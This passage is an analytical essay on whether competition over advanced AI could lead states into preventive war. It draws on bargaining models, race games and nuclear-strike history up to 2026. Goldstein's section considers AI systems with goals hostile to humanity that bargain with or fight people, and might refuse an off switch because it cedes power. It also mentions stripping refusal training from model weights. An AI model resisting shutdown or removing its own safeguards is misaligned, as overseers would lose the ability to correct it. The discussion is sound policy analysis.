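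Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 thought this advantage was extremely large, yet their countries had been at peace for years with the same weapons. Fearon thinks the advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer deals that both sides can accept. The history is less reassuring for AI, because a new system might create the advantage within weeks, before either government had adjusted to it.

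*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the race for superintelligence. It concludes that private information and especially commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of "pre-emptive war" before one state builds it. Most of that risk is actually a risk of preventive war, although a challenger that expected the finished AI to disarm it immediately would have both preventive and pre-emptive motives.

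### Guessing at a hidden programme

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides know how their power will change, but a government watching a secret AI programme would have to guess. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces a study of this problem by political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014). They argue that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from a decision to build something, such as a nuclear weapon. If a rival can see the work, its threat to attack may be enough to stop the work from starting. If the rival cannot see it, a state may try to finish in secret, and the rival, knowing this, may attack a state that is not building anything.

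Even a modest suspicion that the leader has a hidden system might lead the challenger to attack. Suppose the challenger in the worked example does not know whether the leader has a system that will soon reduce the challenger's chance of winning from 50 to 5 per cent. Peace is worth 0.1 to the challenger if the system exists, and up to 0.37 if it doesn't, because the challenger will then stay as strong as it is. War is worth 0.3 in both cases, so the challenger attacks if it thinks there is more than about a 26 per cent chance that the system exists. If its estimates are accurate, nearly three-quarters of the attacks it makes at that level of suspicion will be mistakes, because the leader has no such system.

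A leader that suspects a challenger of secretly catching up would attack on even less evidence. The leader could get 0.7 from war. Peace is worth up to 0.73 to it if the challenger has no hidden programme, but only 0.37 if the challenger has one, so a roughly 8 per cent chance of a hidden programme is enough to make the leader attack. The threshold is this low partly because the model lets the challenger demand peacetime terms that leave the leader little better off than war would. A leader that gained more from peace would attack only if it thought a hidden programme was more likely.

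In these calculations, the worried government must also decide immediately. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a government that can wait. One state can try to build nuclear weapons, and the other has imperfect information about its progress. If they have no agreement, the observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Because its information is imperfect, it sometimes attacks by mistake and sometimes finds out too late that the weapon already exists. Once the weapon exists, the two states in the model do not fight, because they can agree on a new bargain that reflects the new balance of power.

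Waiting is a good strategy for the challenger only if it can tell when time is running out. If the final improvements to an AI took a few weeks, the challenger might have no time to act between noticing them and losing its chance. Knowing this, it might attack earlier, on weaker evidence.

Better intelligence does not always help either. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe find that intelligence, missile defence and sabotage can all have the opposite of their intended effect, and that a policy that discourages one state from seeking nuclear weapons might encourage another. Intelligence may have this effect because a government that trusts its spies can let a programme get closer to success.

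All this makes individual wars very hard to predict. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. The thresholds above likewise show only when attacking would make sense to a government with certain beliefs, so the probability of war depends on how likely governments are to hold those beliefs.

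### Whether the leader can promise restraint

The challenger in the worked example attacks because it expects the leader to take everything. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could persuade its rivals otherwise. Under a policy they call "restraint", the United States would not threaten another country's survival, even if it had an AI that made this easy. It would hold back for its own benefit, since a war with a country of similar strength would do the United States enormous harm even if it won.

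Suppose that a restrained leader would leave the challenger 0.4 of the later benefits. If the challenger were certain of this, peace would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, more than the 0.3 it could get from war. But the challenger needs to be only about 56 per cent confident that the leader will show restraint for peace to hold.

Patell and Guest's model has a similar threshold. The challenger refrains from attacking only if the chance that the leader turns aggressive is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being trampled. In the worked example, war leaves the challenger 0.16 worse off than peace with a restrained leader, and trampling leaves it 0.36 worse off. The challenger therefore accepts at most a 44 per cent chance of aggression, so it must be at least 56 per cent confident that the leader will stay restrained. A government that considered trampling a hundred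 times as bad as war would need to be 99 per cent confident. One that expected a nuclear war might think both outcomes about equally bad, and would then need almost no reassurance.

Even 56 per cent could be hard to reach, for two reasons. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a promise made today has to bind a country that will be far more powerful later. A trillion-dollar fine might mean little to a government whose AI had multiplied the size of its economy. The second, the type-shift problem, is that voters could replace leaders who sincerely intend to show restraint, or those leaders could change their minds when they saw that they could dominate the world.

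A government can try to prove its intentions with a costly signal, an action it would not be willing to take if it were bluffing. Many costly signals would not work here. If the leading state spent a lot of money to show goodwill, its rivals could not infer that it was peaceful, because an aggressive government would have even more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would be willing to spend just as much. An aggressive government would also be willing to commit to keep paying in future, whatever happened. A public promise is a little better because breaking it would damage the leading state's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a country that had become much stronger than they were.

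Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits that the leader would lose if it broke its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would have to be worth at least as much to the leader as domination. In the worked example, a leader that broke its promise would gain the 0.4 it had agreed to leave the challenger, so a deposit worth only 0.04 would not stop it. The leader might also take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and the challenger at the same time.

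Patell and Guest also suggest less drastic measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. They think several weak measures might work together. But some could frighten rivals. If the United States announced new limits on secret AI-designed weapons, other countries might conclude that it was about to have such weapons.

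They admit that restraint would be hard to prove to a challenger that was sure the leader would get a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Their argument is more persuasive when the challenger doubts both. If it thinks there is only an even chance that its power will collapse, it needs to be about 36 per cent confident of restraint instead of 56 per cent. The leader's promise of restraint might also need to last only until the challenger caught up.

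### Promises that a rival could check

Patell and Guest call a step that would make trampling impossible, or nearly impossible, a "foreclosure guarantee". For example, the United States might build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities, or that refused to use them against another country's sovereignty, whoever gave the order. In principle, this could be more convincing than a politician's promise, because engineers can test an AI but nobody can inspect a future president's intentions.

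In practice, the tests would leave considerable doubt. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users keep finding ways around the refusals. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can also remove its refusal training fairly cheaply. The challenger would need to know both that the AI was safe when inspectors saw it and that nobody had altered it since. The AI might also help design a successor without the same limits, or make a scientific discovery that people could turn into a weapon without its help.

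The leader would find it hardest to prove that it has no other AI. A perfect test of one system would be useless if a different one were running in a secret data centre. To rule this out, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole United States. They would also need to learn enough about the known systems to trust the test results. That knowledge could help the challenger build its own AI, so the leader might lose its advantage by proving that it would not misuse it.

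If the guarantee works, it has another drawback, because an AI that nobody could retrain to attack other countries might also be one that nobody could correct if it had some other fault.

Narrower promises look more achievable. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that would work only after an enemy attack. Such a weapon would have to identify correctly which side had started a war, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. A missile that switched itself off over a rival's territory would only have to detect its own location. Rivals could probably agree on a rule like that much sooner than on a test of an AI's intentions, but the rule would reassure them only if it covered most of the leader's weapons.

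### When the AI is itself a party

In these models, governments decide whether to fight, and AI affects only their strength. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers what happens if AI systems are one of the two sides. He assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with people's, can plan strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity.

Such an AI would still have a reason to bargain, because war would destroy things it wanted. This applies even to the risk-neutral AI that Bostrom describes, because Fearon's result does not require the parties to dislike risk. An AI that enjoyed gambling might refuse the usual deals, but by Powell's argument even that AI would prefer a lottery that destroyed nothing to a war.

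Goldstein expects bargaining with an AI to fail unusually often. Scores on AI tests do not measure how likely a system is to win a war, and neither side could use a previous war as a guide. People might also think of AI systems as obedient tools and overestimate their own chances. The AI's power could increase suddenly, through further training or an intelligence explosion. Some of the most important deals would make bargaining harder because they would also shift power. For example, an AI that accepted an off switch would give up much of its power to enforce the rest of the agreement.

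Goldstein also worries that the two sides would not know how to limit a war once it had begun. Human enemies have often stopped at a river or a border, or avoided using nuclear weapons, without a formal agreement, because each could guess where the other would stop. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will too. It may be hard to believe that an AI would hold back when it has no cities or civilians of its own and its data centres may be inside human cities.

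The problem is less severe in a war between two states that both use AI, because each state still has cities to protect. It would get worse if the states let their AI systems make the decisions. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI systems improve and making them more like people in ways that matter for war, perhaps by giving them a territory such as Antarctica.

Goldstein does not apply the model to AI that is vastly stronger than humanity, comparing that situation to people stepping on anthills. The mathematics still works, but the weaker side gets very little. Suppose an AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war, and the damage it would suffer from fighting equals only 0.01 of the value at stake. It will accept any deal that gives it more than 0.98 of that value, so people can keep less than 0.02. A challenger facing a completed singleton would be in much the same position, and its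 best chance of a better deal would be before the catch-up window closed.

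## Game models of a race with sabotage and strikes

Bargaining theory is about why two states that could make a deal might fight anyway. Many models of the AI race leave out the option of making a deal. In these models, each state chooses a policy, such as sabotaging its rival or leaving it alone, and the two choices together determine what each state gets. The choices form an equilibrium if neither state could do better by changing only its own. Researchers using this method disagree about whether rational states would race, hold back or attack, largely because they make different assumptions about what happens to the state that comes second.

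### From sabotage to strikes

Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies*, the RAND paper on the race between the United States and China, starts with a simple game and builds on it. The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would gain from cooperating, which gives the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both commit sabotage. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to keep states from racing, whereas in Root's game they carry it out.

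An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each country gains 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. A country gains 4 instead of 3 by sabotaging a rival that doesn't sabotage it, and 1 instead of 0 by sabotaging one that does. Both countries therefore choose sabotage and gain 1 each.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that might come with an AGI breakthrough. In the example, a country that crippled its rival's programme and then built such a weapon might gain 10, while its victim lost 10. This makes the dilemma harder to escape. In the original game, a penalty of 2 for sabotage would be enough to keep the peace, because a lone saboteur would be left with 2, less than the 3 it would get if neither side sabotaged the other. With wonder weapons, it would still have 8 after the same penalty.

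In the third version, the game is repeated, and Root finds that this makes the competition worse. Repetition often makes cooperation easier because countries can punish cheating in later rounds. Wonder weapons are one possible reason it doesn't here. In the original example, a country that cheats gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round. But if it cheats and gets a weapon that settles the contest, its victim may have no chance to punish it.

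Root then allows pre-emptive strikes, which add to the instability. Each country now has to worry about being attacked while it is still building its weapon, when an attack would most benefit the attacker. Many of these strikes would be preventive rather than pre-emptive.

The only addition that helps is the last, in which Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AGI, its spread to other actors, and misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Even a 5 per cent risk of disaster each year adds up to about 40 per cent over ten years. Root finds that such risks could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. That might prevent a war between them, but it could also lead them to attack a third country that insisted on building its own AGI.

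### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives an exact condition for how large the shared risk would have to be. In its model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will get AGI.

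The winner receives A, and the other country receives B, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. When AGI arrives, both countries lose c if either accelerated. This loss covers dangers such as new weapons of mass destruction, an AI that nobody can control, and conflict between great powers. War is therefore part of the loss from racing, but neither country can choose to attack.

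The table gives one country's expected payoffs if A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Expected payoff | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |

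When the shared cost is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating gives a country 70 instead of 60 if its rival is cautious, and 50 instead of 30 if its rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would each get 60 if they both held back.

When the cost c is 30, a country does better by holding back if its rival holds back (a payoff of 60 against 50), but still does better by accelerating if its rival accelerates (30 against 10). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both equilibria. Restraint becomes an equilibrium when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating alone, which is 20 here.

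Even then, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. At a cost of 30, it needs to see at least a two-thirds chance of that. At a cost of 200, a one-in-ten chance is enough. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the two governments to share an understanding of the risks and to be able to verify each other's restraint.

They also consider a race that lasts many rounds. AGI might arrive in any of them, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. One strategy is to hold back until the rival accelerates, then accelerate for good. Suppose the shared cost is 10 and ordinary progress earns the same at either pace. A country that accelerates first gains 10 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive, the country loses 10, because both will race from then on. Restraint can therefore last if the chance of AGI arriving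 in each round is below 50%.

The model keeps this chance fixed, but Abraham and colleagues recognise that it might rise as technology advances. If both countries knew when it would pass one half, the agreement could unravel long before that date. Neither would fear punishment in the last round before the date, because both would be about to race anyway. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before that either, and so on back to the start.

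The assumption that B is positive also matters, because a country facing a decisive strategic advantage might expect to lose its independence, not just to adopt AGI late. If B were −100, the expected gain from accelerating alone would be 50 instead of 20, and a shared loss of 30 would no longer make restraint stable.

### Why a race might invite an attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two premises they find in the argument for an American race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and act rationally to protect their survival. If both premises are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and would have reason to attack it before it was finished.

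This conclusion depends on premises that Katzke and Futerman do not argue are true. The first premise is demanding because it requires superintelligence to bring a leap in military power so sudden that rivals could not keep up, and to leave a nuclear power unable to threaten retaliation credibly.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a challenger might see attacking a nuclear-armed country as less dangerous than letting that country win, because the challenger might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. Nuclear retaliation would then be possible but not certain, whereas the loss of security from a completed superintelligence would be permanent. Being able to attack without nuclear weapons might make war more likely, because the attacker would see less risk of escalation.

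Katzke and Futerman allow that a race might not bring a serious risk of war if rivals did not realise how important superintelligence was, if the project stayed secret, or if rivals believed they could win.

The first exception contradicts the premise that governments are well informed, and it looks unlikely in practice. In 2024, a US congressional commission publicly recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The same year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". But a government that knows about such statements may not believe them, and would then have little reason to attack.

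Secrecy is also unlikely to work, because Katzke and Futerman expect the project to be too large to hide. A government might still hide its progress, but a challenger that didn't know how advanced the project was might attack it while it was still years from success.

The third exception is the most plausible. A challenger that thinks it can win has less reason to risk a war, but the leader is then no longer sure of victory. A sudden advance by either side could also quickly remove this protection. It is weakest once the leader has a working AI singleton, unless the challenger still expects to catch up in time.

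The leap Katzke and Futerman need is also in tension with the attack they expect, because the advance must be too sudden for rivals to match, yet rivals must see it coming early enough to stop it. They would therefore have to attack based on a forecast, and governments could easily disagree about it or get it wrong.

### The "suicide region"

A close race may end in disaster even if neither side attacks. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the United States and China as trapped in a "suicide region", where both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. The argument comes from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper first titled *The Suicide Region*. "Preemption" here means deploying an AI before a rival does, not attacking the rival.

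In Tan's model, two states can deploy an AGI worth V. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state D. The first to deploy also pays an investment cost I. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

First state: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second state: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same whether a state comes first or second, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. Each state therefore prefers to be first whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the disaster would be. But deploying is worth the risk only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The suicide region is the range of V between these two values.

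For example, suppose the AGI has an even chance of being safe, the investment costs 10 and a disaster costs each state 100. A state would rather be first than second if the AGI is worth more than 20, but it expects to gain from deployment only if the AGI is worth more than 120. If the AGI is worth 80, the first state expects to lose 20 and the second expects to lose 50. If a disaster costs 1,000 instead, the lower threshold is still 20, but the upper one rises to 1,020.

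The race gets worse if each state thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a state gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 per cent, a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and investment still costs 10. The state would rather deploy first if the AGI were worth anything at all, because going first would reduce the risk from its rival. If it gave both systems a 50 per cent chance, it would prefer to go first only if the AGI were worth more than 20. When each state trusts its own AI more, a greater fear of disaster would speed up the race.

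This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who find that a large shared cost can make restraint stable. Tan explains that the countries in their model choose before the race begins, whereas the rival in Tan's model is already racing. The table above fits this explanation, because if the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 20 whether the shared cost is 10 or 30.

Tan's result therefore depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the other state waits. In the example with a value of 80, a state that was sure its rival would never deploy would also hold back, because deploying would leave it 20 worse off. Tan makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack can expect to survive. With the same numbers, a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile only if victory were worth more than 120, and this threshold would be higher if a failed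 attack did more damage.

Monitoring could help while both states were far from AGI. A state that knew its rival could not deploy soon would have time to make its own system safer. But Tan expects monitoring to become dangerous near the end of the race, because a state that saw its rival about to finish might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own.

Tan's main remedies are a financial penalty for unsafe deployment and a shared prize. For the penalty, a state would put up money before deploying an AGI and lose it if no independent body had certified the system as safe. The sum would have to be twice each state's loss from a disaster to align deployment with the interests of both states. Tan accepts that this is impossible in practice, but a smaller sum would still discourage some unsafe deployment.

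Sharing the prize would make coming first less important. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 100, the second state would need to receive about 45 per cent of the value of a safe AGI for deployment to line up with both states' interests. The commitment problem applies here too, since the winner would have to keep sharing after it no longer needed to.

Tan's model does not include an attack, but adding one changes the meaning of the suicide region. At a value of 80, a state that expects to lose 20 by deploying first would prefer any attack that was sure to stop its rival and lose it less than 20, because it could then leave its own unsafe system switched off. If a disaster meant a loss of 1,000, the state would expect to lose 470 by deploying first, so it would accept much larger losses from an attack. A larger potential disaster may therefore make war more likely without affecting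 the race to deploy.

### Assumed payoffs and missing players

In these models, an attack is most attractive when coming second is intolerable, waiting brings no safety and the attack is likely to work. The models can show how these assumptions lead to war, but not whether a real government would face such a choice. The payoffs are assumed rather than measured, and modest changes to them can reverse the result.

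In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the shared loss is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They acknowledge that two reckless projects might be more dangerous than one. Suppose the loss is 30 if one country accelerates and 60 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival now gets 10 by holding back and 0 by accelerating. Holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither country has a reason to race.

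Different assumptions also help explain why researchers reach opposite conclusions. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. *The Selfish Moratorium* (Roussel et al., 2026) finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions. It treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

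Policy could change some of the payoffs. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If resilience let a country come second without losing its independence, that country would have less reason to race or attack.

Most of these models also have only two players. Tan expects the main result to hold with more players, because each would still share the harm from a disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between firms. Below a critical number of firms, they expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though they expect to end up worse off.

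More challengers might make a deliberate attack on the leader less likely, however, because each would prefer another to take the risk. Suppose stopping the leader is worth 50 to every challenger, and an attack always works but reduces the attacker's payoff by 20. A single challenger would attack. Two challengers that cannot coordinate have an equilibrium in which each attacks with a probability of 60 per cent, leaving a 16 per cent chance that neither does. With three, the chance that nobody attacks rises to about 25 per cent. This assumes all the challengers judge the danger correctly. If they made independent mistakes, each additional challenger could start a war over a threat that did not exist.

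## Past decisions to attack or tolerate a rival's weapons programme

The payoffs in the game models are invented, but governments have faced a similar choice. Several times since 1945, a state has had to decide whether to use force to stop a rival from developing nuclear weapons. Some attacked, but none has yet attacked a great power's programme.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest precedent for a state with an AI singleton is the United States during the four years when it alone had atomic bombs. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes the United States as the undisputed world power of the period, relatively unscathed by the Second World War while the Soviet Union faced massive reconstruction.

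Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. In January 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any untrusted country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced American planning, but leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a national ideal.

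The most open calls for preventive war came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested that the United States consider starting a war for the sake of peace. Soon afterwards, the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, who had offered to bomb the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to. According to Time's *Background For War*, President Truman muffled official discussion of preventive war, but ordinary Americans kept talking about it.

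The objection was partly moral, but the military case for an attack was also weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, a plan called Pincher depended on forward air bases that were not yet available. In May 1949, a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. A leader in AI could be in the same position if it had the world's most powerful system but no quick way to use it to control its rivals.

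American officials also thought they had more time than they did. Groves expected the monopoly to last as long as twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, had correctly guessed that a capable country could catch up in three or four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet test.

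American restraint may have been partly due to a mistake, since a government that expects four more years of safety has little reason to fight now. A leader that could track its rivals closely and knew its monopoly would end in six months might act differently. But the American lead in bombs and bombers kept growing into the 1950s, and the government still did not attack, even though senior officials worried a great deal about losing that lead (Trachtenberg 1988, *A "Wasting Asset"*). Eisenhower's government considered preventive war and formally rejected it at the end of 1954.

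### China's bomb in the 1960s

The next serious debate was about China, a much weaker country. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct it from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be extremely dangerous. In July 1963, he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested.

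The following April, a State Department planner named Robert Johnson argued that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb. He expected China to have a small force that would not much change the balance of power, and thought China would be unlikely to use it unless attacked first. He also argued that bombing would gain a few years at most, and that American intelligence might not have found all the sites. On 15 September 1964, the president's senior advisers agreed that they would rather see a Chinese test than launch an unprovoked attack alone. They were still willing to consider a joint operation with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador took the Chinese bomb for granted. China tested it on 16 October. The device used enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium.

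Five years later, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over a border river in March 1969, and in August a Soviet embassy official asked an American diplomat how Washington would react to such a strike. The American answer was discouraging, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Its reasons are less clear than the American ones because much less of the Soviet record is open. China had tested a hydrogen bomb by then and might have been able to retaliate with a few weapons. A raid could also have started a long land war. The threat may have been partly intended to make China negotiate, since border talks began that October.

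### Do declining powers start wars?

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dominant military powers usually start major wars when they expect a deep and unavoidable decline. The main example is Germany in 1914, which had the strongest army in Europe but feared that Russia would overtake it within a few years. A state that is already weak has less reason to attack because it would probably lose. Copeland thinks that when there are several great powers, a declining one will attack only if it is clearly stronger than each of the others, since it may have to fight more than one of them.

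Critics dispute both the history and the general rule. Many historians do not accept that German leaders deliberately chose a general war in 1914, and ideology strongly shaped Hitler's plans for conquest in 1939. Declining powers also often give way peacefully, as Britain did when the United States overtook it. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) studied 18 cases since 1870 in which one great power overtook another in economic rank. They found that the declining state cut back its commitments in at least 11 of them.

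Copeland can answer that these declines were not steep enough, or that the state had safer ways to slow them. The book argues that fear of decline led America to take a hard line towards the Soviet Union after 1945 without going to war. But the theory becomes harder to test if any peaceful decline can be called not steep enough. For AI, the theory suggests that the leader is the more likely attacker, as Burdette and Demelash also judge. It gives less reason to expect an attack from a challenger that is already far behind in both AI and conventional forces.

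### Iraq, Syria and a computer worm

Israel has attacked where the great powers held back. On 7 June 1981, its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating, but the raid did not end Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that this pursuit had been drifting before the attack, and that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein committed far more people and money to a secret programme based on enriching uranium. Outsiders largely missed it until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors. By then, Iraq was much closer to a weapon than it had been in 1981.

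The raid on Syria went better for Israel. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. The United States had seen the same intelligence but declined to bomb the reactor, partly because the CIA had found no plant for turning its fuel into bomb material. Syria cleared the rubble, denied that there had been a reactor and did not retaliate. It is not known to have tried again. Syria depended on foreign help and had put almost all of its programme into one building, so a single raid destroyed most of it.

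Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, was an attempt to get a similar result without bombs. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time. Some officials thought the worm had delayed Iran's programme by a year or more, but the plant's total output of enriched uranium kept rising, and Lindsay (2013) concludes in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that the damage was small and temporary. Unlike later attacks on the same plant, Stuxnet did not lead to war.

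### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, and the United States joined by hitting the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Together they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the campaign, American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. According to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), their estimate afterwards was nine months to a year, so the bombing added roughly six months.

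The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In May, after two months of attacks and a truce, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported that the American estimate had not changed. Most of the new attacks had hit conventional military targets, although Israel also struck some important nuclear ones. Some analysts thought few major nuclear targets remained that bombs could safely destroy. The campaign had begun with attacks on a few nuclear sites, but *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026) describes much of the fighting after it resumed on 7 July as a struggle over the Strait of Hormuz.

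The largest gap in the damage estimates is Iran's enriched uranium, whose location inspectors have not been able to confirm. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) gives one research institute's estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms may lie buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy equipment if they could reach them.

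On 27 October 2026, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the bombed sites (WGAU, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes*, 2026). This is better news for the attackers than the six-month figure, which is an estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, not a forecast of when it will have one. Seventeen months after the first strikes, Iran is not known to have built one.

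But the agency can judge only the sites it knows about, and the strikes have left a smaller programme that is much harder to see. Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has told the agency that it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, Associated Press reported the same day. Since autumn 2025, Western intelligence has also tracked centrifuges being moved into a site under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. In *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, Ben-Yishai (2026) argues that an attack there would require proof of nuclear activity, new stocks of American bunker-busting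 bombs and accuracy to within metres.

### When states attack and what they gain

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear facilities, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged and if the country building the weapon was highly autocratic. The United States might judge that all three conditions hold for a Chinese AI programme. It saw China the same way in 1964, when it considered attacking the country's nuclear programme but decided against it.

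Individual leaders may account for some of the difference. In *All Options on the Table* (2021), Whitlark argues that presidents take office with firm beliefs about how dangerous nuclear proliferation is, and that these beliefs affect whether they consider force. Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, faced nearly the same Chinese programme, but Kennedy took the idea of attacking it much more seriously. An election during the catch-up window could therefore change the risk of war even if neither side's AI improved.

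*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) finds that attacks have sometimes delayed a weapons programme, usually by a modest amount. The best evidence that an attack can make a government more determined comes from Osirak, though Syria is the best evidence that this doesn't always happen. There are too few cases to say which outcome is typical. Governments also tend to bomb the programmes they think they can stop, so an attack on a harder target would probably be less effective than these were.

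### The law on striking first

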